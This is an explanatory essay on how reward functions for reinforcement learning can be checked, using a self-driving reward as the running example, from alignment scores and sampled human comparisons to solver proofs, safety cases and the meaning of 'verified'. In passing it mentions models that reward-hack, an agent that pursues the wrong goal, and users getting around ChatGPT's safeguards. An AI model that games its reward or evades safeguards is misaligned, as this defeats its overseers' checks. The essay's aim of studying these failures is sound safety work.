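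Their driving example has four options. Arriving safely has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. (The one-kilometre trips in the running example have these returns when c = 55.) The fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of crashing, so its return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The reward ranks the gamble above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The other five pairs are in the right order and there are no ties, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

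The same four options give different scores for other values of c:

| c | Return of the gamble | Reversed pairs | Score | Collision rate at which driving breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.2 | 2 | 0.33 | One every 300 m |
| 55 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 | One every 5.5 km |
| 100 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | One every 10 km |
| 1,000,000 | about −100,000 | 0 | 1 | One every 100,000 km |

The last two rewards both get a perfect score. Only a gamble with a much rarer crash, such as one in 50,000 trips, would distinguish them. The score also counts every reversed pair equally, whether the mistake is trivial or fatal.

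Potential-based shaping leaves the score unchanged if the two sides of every comparison start from the same state, or from the same mix of states. Shaping lowers a trajectory's return by the potential of its starting state, so two drives that both start at home lose the same amount and keep their order. If one drive starts at home, where the potential is 5, and the other starts on a motorway, where it is 0, returns of 10 and 8 become 5 and 8, which reverses their order. For tasks that never end, Muslimani and colleagues prove that this condition on starting states is both necessary and sufficient.

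Ranking takes time, so they checked how many trajectories a person needs to rank in the hunger-and-thirst game. They scored 54 reward functions on small sets of trajectories and again on a set of 1,200. The scores from 12 trajectories had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the scores from 1,200, so roughly nine in ten pairs of reward functions came out in the same order. The correlation was 0.93 with 25 trajectories and 0.98 with 100. The 12 were deliberately varied, with four each from agents that performed badly, moderately and well.

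This is encouraging for anyone who wants to compare candidate rewards with little effort. But the game has only 64 situations, and the researchers used its performance measure in place of a person's ranking. A dozen drives could easily leave out whole kinds of behaviour that matter on real roads.

### Tuning and learning with the score

Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than writing one. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a craft on a pad. One of the researchers, serving as the expert, had compared pairs of recorded landings and picked the better one in each pair. All participants saw the return their current weights gave each recording, and six also saw the alignment score.

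Agents trained on the final rewards from the group with the score landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the group without it. The researchers report that the difference is statistically significant on a one-sided test, but the groups were very small. The second group's average of 0.20 had a standard error of 0.20, which is what five people would produce if one person's reward always worked and the other four never did. Participants with the score also reported a lower workload, though they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

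The second half of the paper removes the manual tuning by training a reward model to maximise the score. The original score is no use for this, because it jumps when a pair changes order and stays flat the rest of the time, so it doesn't show which small change to a weight would help. The researchers replace it with the average over all pairs of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first trajectory and −1 if they prefer the second. The tanh function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a larger α makes the rise steeper and the result closer to the original score.

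In this version, the penalty for contradicting a label levels off as the difference in returns grows, which also limits the influence of any one pair. Under the usual loss function for preferences, the penalty keeps growing, so a few wrong labels can distort the whole reward. The researchers prove that, in the limit of large α, random labelling errors don't change which reward is best as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong. In three simulated tasks, their rewards matched or beat those trained with the usual loss, and in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 they captured different driving styles more distinctly.

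A reward fitted this way will score well on the comparisons it was fitted to. So will a reward that a person has adjusted 44 times while watching the score, though to a lesser degree. Both need to be tested on a separate set of comparisons.

### Certifying weights with a few questions

In one special case, a few comparisons can be enough to verify a reward. In 2021, Brown, Schneider and Niekum proposed value alignment verification, which looks for the smallest set of questions that will show whether an agent's values match a person's. The method is easiest to understand when the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

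The driving reward adds w₁ for each metre driven and subtracts w₂ for each collision. If a person would rather stay parked, which scores 0, than drive 500 metres and crash once, the reward matches that preference only if 500w₁ − w₂ is less than 0. On a graph with w₁ on one axis and w₂ on the other, this rules out everything on one side of a straight line through the origin, which is half of all possible weights.

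Someone who already has a candidate reward can choose questions close to where it changes its mind. Suppose the candidate has c = 1,000,000, so that a collision cancels out 100,000 km of driving. The person answers two questions:

- Is 110,000 km of driving with one collision better than no driving at all?
- Is 90,000 km of driving with one collision better than no driving at all?

If they answer yes and then no, their own value of c lies between 900,000 and 1,100,000. Two answers are enough to check the collision penalty to within 10% for every possible drive. Random comparisons between ordinary trips would not do this, however many were made. A reward with more features needs more questions, because its weights can be wrong in more ways.

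Finding unknown weights takes longer than checking a candidate. *REVEALE*, by Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, calculates that k random comparisons leave 1/2ᵏ of the possible weights on average, or 1/128 after seven. This looks too optimistic, because a consistent person's later answers are partly implied by the earlier ones. With two weights and questions equally likely to divide the possibilities in any direction, seven random comparisons leave an average of one-eighth. Reaching 1/128 with seven questions requires choosing each one to split the remaining possibilities in half.

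The certificate depends on several assumptions, and each one can fail in the driving example:

| Assumption | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences are a weighted sum of the features | Someone who minds a fatal crash far more than a scrape has no single value of c, so their answers about scrapes don't apply to fatal crashes. |
| The features cover everything the person cares about | The two questions don't mention red lights, so a reward that ignores red lights passes. |
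| The person makes no mistakes | One wrong answer rules out the correct weights. Someone who is right 95% of the time gets ten answers in a row right only 60% of the time. |
| The questions vary the features separately | If every drive with a collision also includes hard braking, the answers determine only the combined penalty. |
| The agent acts on the reward | An agent like the one in CoinRun can have a correct reward and still pursue something else. |

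Mahmud and colleagues add that value alignment verification checks only situations that occur in training, and that it can detect a wrong reward but not repair it. Muslimani and colleagues object that the method gives only a pass or a fail and doesn't measure partial agreement.

### What a clean sample guarantees

These assumptions are doubtful for most learned rewards, and the evidence is only a sample of comparisons. Suppose we draw n pairs of trajectories independently at random, and the reward agrees with a person's judgment on all of them. If the true rate of disagreement is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is below 5% when p is greater than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so we can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than that bound.

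| Independent comparisons, all in agreement | Disagreement rate is below |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 66 | 4.4% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Agreement on all 66 pairs from a ranking of 12 trajectories doesn't show with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 4.4%, because the pairs aren't independent. If the person and the reward both put A above B and B above C, they must also agree about A and C, so the third pair adds no information. Errors also come in clusters. If the reward misjudges a behaviour that occurs in one trajectory in ten, there is a 28% chance that none of the 12 contains it, and then none of the 66 pairs can reveal the error. Splitting the 12 trajectories into six separate pairs makes the comparisons independent, but agreement on all six only shows with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 39%.

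The bound also applies only to pairs from the same source as the sample, and training moves the agent away from that source, as with the wheel-turn reward. If one pair in 1,000 includes a car stuck on ice, there is a 74% chance that 300 random pairs include no such car. The tester would correctly conclude that the reward and the person disagree on fewer than 1% of pairs like these, but the trained agent would be on the ice nearly all the time.

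A tester should draw new comparisons from the trained agent's behaviour. This gives a bound that applies to that agent, but only until it trains further. The check also comes after training rather than before it.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Random sampling is a slow way to find rare faults. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), software proposes the situations in which a reward is most likely to fail. The paper starts from engineers' usual practice of writing a reward that produces good driving in a few traffic scenes, running into a scene where it doesn't, revising the reward and repeating.

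Their method treats the engineer's reward as evidence about what the engineer wants rather than taking it literally, since many other rewards would have produced equally good driving in the scenes considered so far. It then looks for a new scene that would best narrow down these possibilities. The engineer sees how the car behaves there and supplies a reward that works.

Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution tried this on a simulated car that had to merge into another lane. Each expert designed rewards over four rounds, using scenes chosen by the method, at random, or by how closely other cars and obstacles surrounded the car. The rewards designed with the method's scenes led to the fewest violations in separate test scenes, based on seven criteria such as collisions and driving off the road.

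Some of the useful scenes had little traffic. In one, the car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. In some of the scenes that the experts rated as the worst failures, the car violated none of the seven criteria but, for example, narrowly avoided a collision. A purely automatic search for violations would have missed those scenes.

He and Dragan say they have no formal guarantee that the method will find edge cases. It can only propose scenes from its collection, so a car that later meets something very different can still fail in an unexpected way. The method also has to plan a drive for every candidate reward in every candidate scene, which is practical for a simple simulator but takes a lot of computation for most other tasks.

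Mahmud and colleagues look for faults in a car's reward function by having a tester check explanations of the reward instead of watching the car. In their example, a driver always stops for a person walking dogs, and the recordings never show a dog alone. Rewards for stopping for people with dogs, for people or dogs, and for any object fit these recordings equally well. The tester asks for an explanation of the reward in one situation, such as when the car meets the person and the dogs, and the system shows the reward and how much each feature contributed to it. A low contribution from "dog" reveals the fault, even without a recording of a dog alone. The tester then rejects the explanation and picks a better one from alternatives that also fit the recordings.

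In simulation, this achieved the best possible performance on the dog task when the explanations showed whether each feature raised or lowered the reward. Saliency maps, which showed only the size of each feature's contribution, gave worse results than no explanations (an average return of −13.5 compared with −6.1, where the best possible was −2.6). More recordings of the same kind eventually stopped helping because they contained no information about the missing situations.

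Mahmud and colleagues assume that the person's feedback is accurate, and they report no study with people. When the reward is a weighted sum, the more successful kind of explanation is just the list of weights. Approving that list requires the same skill as inspecting the formula, which people do unreliably. Asking about one specific situation may make this easier, but this still needs to be tested.

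### Asking about the feature in doubt

Two 2026 studies from the same group at MIT automate the search for the gap. The first, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), considers a robot that learns from demonstrations to carry a cup of coffee. If the cup always stays upright but passes the laptop at widely varying distances, the demonstrator may not care about the laptop or may have been concentrating on the cup. The robot can't tell which from the demonstrations, so it measures how much each feature varies, names the one it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it.

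Twelve people gave a real robot arm extra demonstrations in three ways: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out the task under its current reward, or after being told of a feature whose role in the reward was still uncertain. The researchers measured how much the extra demonstrations improved the learned reward, as a fraction of the range of true rewards among the test trajectories.

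| What the person received | Average change in performance |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| A view of the robot's current behaviour | −0.016 |
| The name of the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

The differences are significant but small, and they don't come from better demonstrations alone. When the robot had named a feature, the learning method gave that feature extra weight in the new demonstrations, on the assumption that the person had concentrated on it. Without this weighting, the +0.021 became −0.017. With the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The main benefit of naming the feature may be that it gives the learning method information about what the person was attending to.

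The result for watching the robot matters more for inspection. Participants often misidentified which feature was at fault, even though they knew all four goals of the task and had just seen the robot perform it badly. However, naming the feature didn't reduce their workload, and five of the 12 participants preferred it, the same number as preferred watching the robot.

In the follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot asks people to choose between two trajectories instead of giving another demonstration. It keeps what it learned about the features that the demonstrations covered well and discards its beliefs about the uncertain ones, because misleading beliefs would waste the first few questions. As a result, its questions concern the uncertain features. In simulation, this improved performance by an average of 13% over a standard method after five questions.

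Another 12 people answered ten questions for each task. Discarding the misleading beliefs and naming the uncertain feature each significantly improved the learned reward, and doing both helped more than their separate effects would suggest. This time, naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer, and people reported a lower workload.

In both user studies, the robot was told which feature was uncertain, so neither study tested whether it could identify that feature with real people. In the simulations, the robot sometimes misdiagnosed a well-covered feature as uncertain, discarded good information about it, and started from a worse position.

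Concentrating on one feature also has a drawback. In simulations with a single uncertain feature, performance rose over the first few questions and then declined, because answers about the distance to a person don't show how to weigh that distance against spilling the coffee. One participant was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature. Tests that use targeted questions should therefore include some comparisons in which several features change at once.

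The follow-up showed people its trajectories in simulation because a real robot would need a safety filter, and people would then see only acceptable behaviour. Merker and colleagues cite earlier work which found that reward models calibrated only on acceptable behaviour give too much reward to behaviour that people reject. A test set for a driving reward likewise needs to include some crashes.

### Errors in the human judgments

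All these tests treat the person's answers as the standard, and Muslimani and colleagues warn that the alignment score can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person really believes. Even random mistakes distort the score. If a person gets 10% of pairs wrong, a perfect reward will score about 0.8, and a reward that reproduces some of their mistakes will score higher.

Human mistakes also make a sample with no disagreements almost impossible to get. If 5% of answers are wrong, a perfect reward would agree with all 300 independent answers about once in five million attempts. The tester will therefore see some disagreements and must find out whether the reward or the person is wrong. If three people judged each pair and the tester used the majority answer, a 5% error rate would fall to about 0.7%, provided that the people make their mistakes independently.

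People who watch the same video can all miss the same thing, such as how hard a robot arm is pressing on a patient. A majority vote then confirms the error. So does a loss function designed to tolerate random noise, because its guarantee requires each answer to be more likely right than wrong. Asking more people to watch the same video doesn't help, but showing them a force reading next to it might.

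People can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. A passenger in a hurry and a nervous one will rank the same drives differently, and no single reward can match both rankings. Muslimani and colleagues leave the case of several experts to future work. The existing studies avoid the problem by using one expert, a performance measure or a list of goals that the researchers wrote. Before concluding that a reward scoring 0.7 is flawed, a tester should have two people rank the same trajectories and compute the score between their rankings. If that score is also about 0.7, the reward agrees with each person about as well as they agree with each other.

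## What "verifiable" can mean without a proof

If a reward function's scores match two people's judgments about as well as those judgments match each other, the function has passed a useful test, but passing is not a proof. Whether its designer can call it "verified" depends on how the word is defined.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, define verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments, and they distinguish this from formal verification. They also complain that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess. "This reward captures good driving" is a good example of such a claim.

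### Six claims about one formula

The table gives six more precise claims about the driving reward with c = 1,000,000. The test results are invented.

| Claim | Procedure | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driving instructor can follow the formula. | Ask her to explain each term. | Her explanation | Whether she would score an unfamiliar step correctly |
| Readers correctly predict the reward of at least 95% of new steps. | Quiz them on steps they haven't seen. | A measured error rate | Whether those are the right rewards |
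| The reward ranks crashing below staying parked, and breaks even at a collision rate the designer accepts. | Work out the returns. | A pass or a fail on each check | Faults that neither check covers, such as ignoring red lights |
| It disagrees with people on fewer than 8% of pairs of drives like the recorded ones. | Compare it with human judgments on 300 independent pairs, of which 285 agree. | A bound with 95% confidence | Drives unlike the recorded ones |
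| An extra collision always lowers the reward of a step. | Use algebra or a solver. | A proof | What the collision sensor registers, and how whole drives compare |
| The trained car has fewer than one collision per 100,000 km on the test roads. | Drive it 300,000 km there without a collision. | A bound with 95% confidence | Other roads, and the car's behaviour after more training |

None of the other claims follows from the first, because a readable formula can still fail the checks, contradict human judgments or even reward collisions. With c = 3 instead of 1,000,000, the formula is just as easy to follow, but it ranks crashing halfway above staying parked and contradicts most people on two of the six pairs in the earlier ranking exercise. Changing the minus sign to a plus makes it no harder to follow, but every collision then raises the reward.

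The claim about prediction comes closest to following from the first claim. But someone who explains both terms correctly may still subtract c only once for a step with two collisions, and only a quiz would reveal the mistake. The claim about the trained car also depends on the training. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned the wrong goal from a correct reward.

Without a proof, a claim about a trained agent's failure rate needs a lot of testing. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) say in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that if a self-driving car went a million miles without a test driver intervening, this would suggest that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That slightly overstates the evidence, because a car with exactly that failure rate has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Over three million miles, the chance of no failures would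 fall to 5%. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the result could stop holding if other drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars.

### Proving properties of a small expression

Readability helps most with proofs about the expression itself. An expression with few terms and simple operations is easier for a person to read and for software to analyse.

One technique, interval arithmetic, replaces each input with the range of values it can take. Suppose the car advances between 0 and 2 metres in a step and has at most one collision. Then 0.01 · d lies between 0 and 0.02, c · k lies between 0 and 1,000,000, and the reward lies between −1,000,000 and 0.02. These bounds hold for every step within those ranges, including steps nobody has recorded.

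*Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (2021) explains that the calculated range always contains the true one but can be too wide. For example, subtracting the range from a to b from itself gives a range from a − b to b − a, although any number minus itself is 0. The same thing happens if someone compares a step with an extra collision to the same step without it:

(0.01 · d − c · (k + 1)) − (0.01 · d − c · k)

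The answer is always −c. But interval arithmetic treats the two d's as if they could differ, and the two k's too, so it gives a range from −2c − 0.02 to 0.02. Because the range extends above zero, it doesn't confirm that the extra collision lowers the reward. Cancelling the matching terms first solves the problem. So does calculating how fast the reward changes with k while d stays fixed, which also gives −c.

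*Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression with NSGA-III* (2022) describes the trade-off between pessimistic and optimistic ways of checking whether a formula obeys a rule. A pessimistic method, such as interval arithmetic, never accepts a formula that breaks the rule, but it rejects some that obey it. An optimistic method, such as testing a sample of points, may accept a formula that breaks the rule, but it never rejects one that obeys it. *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021) builds the pessimistic check into the search for a formula, so the search can favour formulas that obey the rules. Both papers are about fitting formulas to data in general, but the same would apply to a reward formula with known input ranges.

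A constraint solver is a program that searches for values that meet a list of conditions. To prove a property, an engineer uses the solver to search for values that violate it. If the solver establishes that none exist, the property holds.

For one-kilometre trips, the engineer could ask the solver for a trip with a collision that scores at least as much as some trip without one. At c = 5.1, the solver would find one, such as a crash just short of the destination. At c = 10.1, it would find none, which proves that every trip with a collision scores below every trip without one. The proof relies on total progress always being between zero and one kilometre, which isn't in the formula. With the same reward, some 10 km trips with a collision score at least as much as some without one.

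Software like this might have caught two mistakes that researchers missed or found late. Interval arithmetic could have exposed the equality test that stops the agent's position from affecting the PixelCopter reward. The aircraft reward tree has no distance threshold below 43.3, so a solver set to search for a near-collision that scores as well as the correct distance would have found one. Somebody still has to think of checking for near-collisions, but they don't have to work out the answer by reading the tree.

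### Decision trees made for proof

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used a solver to check policies instead of rewards. Their method, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network policy, giving the most weight to states where a wrong action would do the most harm. They chose trees because software can analyse them efficiently.

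The researchers tried this on a simplified version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a frictionless box and a paddle has to stop it from hitting the floor. The neural network averaged a perfect score over 50 test games, and a tree with 31 nodes also had a perfect score. They then used a solver called Z3 to look for a starting position from which the tree would lose, and found one. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Fifty test games could easily miss this fault, because 50 perfect games are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a loss rate of almost 6%.

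The researchers found two repairs. They could add a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problem case, or lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

This proof assumes that the ball starts in the top half of the screen and has a minimum vertical speed. The researchers could not prove that a tree never loses the real Atari game, because they had no model of how that game moves from one state to the next. For a third task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, the proof uses a simplified model of the motion and covers ten time steps, while a perfect run in their tests lasts 200.

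For the Atari game, they instead proved only how far a state can change without changing the policy's action. This took under three seconds per state for a tree with 769 nodes. A tool that checks neural networks took 12 to 649 seconds on each of four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

Few people could work through a tree with 769 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that deep VIPER trees don't meet Lipton's simulatability criterion for interpretability, because people can't do the calculations themselves. A format that helps a solver therefore may not help a human reader. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people don't need to understand the system or even the proof, as long as they understand the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

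### What a guarantee depends on

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee combines a specification of which effects are acceptable, a model of how the AI system affects the world, and a verifier that checks the system against both. They grade all three:

| Part | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
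| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | A proof short enough for people to read and check |
| Specification (0–7) | None | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in every context |
| World model (0–5) | None, with assumptions hidden in the data and the system | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |

They say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

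These scales can also describe checks on a reward. The proof that an extra collision lowers the reward of a step would score at or near the top of the verifier scale, and it needs no world model. But its specification is one hand-written property, which belongs at level 3. Approval by a human reader scores 0 on the verifier scale because it provides no quantitative guarantee. Its specification is at level 1, where people judge safety by intuition, though a good reader's intuitions may cover far more of what matters on a road than the proved property does.

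A proof about behaviour is also only as reliable as its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A one-kilometre trip at 60 km/h takes 600 steps at ten steps per second. With ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability of safety for the whole trip is only about 55%.

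Critics of this programme focus on the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that its supporters have taken the problem and "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which starts from people's specific worries. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that people should be extremely sceptical of claims that formal verification will soon give strong guarantees against major AI threats.

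Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is an advantage when someone can check the assumptions. "No trip is longer than a kilometre" is easy to check against a map. An assumption about how other drivers will behave in fog is much harder to check, and a proof based on it could give people more confidence than they should have.

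### What a written reward is evidence of

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the settings the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, and the robot drives into some. There was no lava where she tested the robot, so a reward with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there. The missing penalty is therefore not evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

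In their model, the probability that a designer writes a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × the expected true return of the behaviour it produces in the designer's setting)

where β is higher for a more competent designer. Bayes' theorem turns this into probabilities for what the designer really wants.

Suppose the designer of the driving reward was thinking of one-kilometre trips in clear weather and wrote c = 3, but might want either c = 3 or c = 1,000,000. A capable agent arrives safely in clear weather with either value, so the written 3 is no evidence for one over the other. In fog, suppose one trip in ten ends in a crash halfway. Driving then has an expected return of 9.2 if the designer wants c = 3, and about −100,000 if the designer wants c = 1,000,000. Staying parked returns 0 either way, so a cautious agent that takes both possibilities seriously will stay parked.

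Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that agents using this kind of inference and cautious planning avoided lava in simulated grids, even when the designer had not built a lava detector. The method needs an accurate description of the settings the designer considered. It may also make an agent too cautious to be useful when it encounters anything new.

The same reasoning applies to inspectors. If someone approves c = 3 while thinking only of clear weather, their approval is evidence about clear weather. Nobody can tell whether it extends to fog unless the inspector records which situations they considered.

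### Safety cases

Other industries combine incomplete pieces of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Brundage and colleagues describe a framework, common in aviation, nuclear power and defence, in which arguments link evidence to claims. The evidence can include tests, experience, the design itself and formal analysis. A claim without justification counts as an assumption.

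For the car, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to test on public roads with a driver on board. This could rest on narrower claims:

- The reward ranks outcomes acceptably.
- The collision sensor works.
- The agent has learned to avoid collisions.
- The driver can take over in time.

Reading the formula supports part of the first claim and none of the others. If nobody has tested the collision sensor, the safety case has to list the sensor's reliability as an assumption, which a reviewer can object to.

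In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend avoiding positive reinforcement for reward hacking, checking training data with both AI agents and people, and tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their tasks. The guidelines cover training but not deployment. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run.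 A veto protects against pressure to continue, but it doesn't help a reviewer notice a flaw in a reward.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

### Should "verified" mean "proved"?

One side of the dispute would keep "verified" for proofs and use "tested" or "validated" for everything else. The simplified Pong tree is good evidence for this view. It had played perfectly, so its makers could have called it verified under a looser definition, but it could still lose. Dalrymple and colleagues give the larger example of ChatGPT, which went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its public release. Unaided reading seems even less reliable, judging by the researchers who chose the worse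 of two four-number rewards about a third of the time.

People also drop qualifications when they repeat a claim. "Verified by two engineers for short trips in clear weather" can easily become "verified" in an advertisement, and customers will take it as a guarantee. "Inspected by two engineers" would still be true if it were shortened to "inspected".

Others accept "verified" for weaker evidence if the writer states what was claimed, who read the function, what procedure they followed and what the scope was. They can reply that people omit the conditions of proofs just as easily. For example, "proved never to lose" leaves out the conditions on the ball's starting position and minimum speed. A proof that covers ten steps of balancing a pole may also be less useful than a test that covers 200.

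A stronger argument is that nobody can prove the most important claim about a reward, that it matches what people want. If only proofs count, a team that compared its reward with 3,000 human judgments must call it unverified, just like a team that glanced at the formula. A team that proved something trivial about one minus sign could use the word "verified". Brundage and colleagues want people's confidence in a claim to be proportional to the evidence, which is easier if the vocabulary allows for degrees. "Validated" is a poor substitute because engineers already use it for checking the specification itself.

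Writers could avoid much of the disagreement by applying "verified" to a claim about a reward instead of to the reward itself. Both sides can accept "we verified that an extra collision lowers the reward of a step" because that claim has a proof. "We verified the reward" has no proof and doesn't specify a claim, procedure or scope, so neither side should accept it.

They still disagree about sentences such as "we verified that the reward agrees with our raters on 95% of 300 pairs". The strict side has the better argument here, because "tested" would be just as informative and harder to misquote. But that argument is about "verified", which reports a result. "Verifiable" only means that a procedure could expose a false claim, and limiting the word to proofs would exclude most of the claims worth checking.

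### What an inspection report would need

Under either usage, other people need the same facts to judge a human inspection:

- the exact reward, including its constants, together with the discount factor, the time step and the rules for ending an episode
- each claim the inspectors examined, and what would have counted against it
- who the inspectors were, whether they had helped to write the reward, and how long they spent
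- what else they used, such as recordings, sensor tests or a solver
- which situations they considered
- what faults they found, and what changed as a result
- how often the same people catch planted faults in similar rewards

The last item is the easiest to leave out, but it determines how much the inspectors' approval lowers the chance of a flaw. Suppose 20 of every 100 rewards submitted for inspection are flawed, and the inspectors catch 60% of flawed rewards and wrongly reject 10% of sound ones. They will approve 8 flawed rewards and 72 sound ones, so an approved reward has a 10% chance of being flawed, down from 20% before inspection. If they caught 95% of flawed rewards, the chance would fall to about 1.4%. These figures assume that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, and the people who plant them can't be sure of that.

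Under the strict usage, the report would describe the reward as "inspected" and list any proofs separately, with their assumptions. Under the graded usage, it could say, "Two engineers who did not write the formula read it and verified that, on one-kilometre trips, crashing halfway scores lower than staying parked." The inspectors could also meet the strict standard by including their calculation, 5 − 1,000,000 < 0, which is a proof that anyone can check.
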